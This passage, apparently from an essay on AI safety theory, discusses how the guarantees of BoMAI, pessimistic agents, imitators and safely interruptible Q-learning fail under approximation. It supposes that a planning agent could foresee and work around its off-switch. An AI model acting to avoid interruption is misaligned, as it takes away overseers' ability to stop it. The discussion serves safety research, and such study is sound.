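Approximation causes different problems for each design. BoMAI's short episodes are easy to copy, but its theorem also requires the memory penalty and the exact most probable model. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter call the full agent "wildly intractable". A practical pessimist might compare a few dozen learned models, but this would not protect against a danger that none of them predicted. An approximate imitator could discard the true policy too early and then give some actions more probability than the demonstrator would.

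Newer universal agents may not fit these designs either. Kim and Lee's AIQI, for example, predicts only rewards, so a pessimistic version would have no world models from which to choose the worst. Someone would have to redefine pessimism in terms of its reward predictions and prove the guarantee again.

Safe interruptibility loses the least when put into practice, because Q-learning already runs on ordinary computers. But the Q-learning result covers only agents that learn the value of their actions from experience. An agent that plans with a model of the world could work out what the switch does before anyone uses it, so its designers would also have to make its plans ignore future interruptions.
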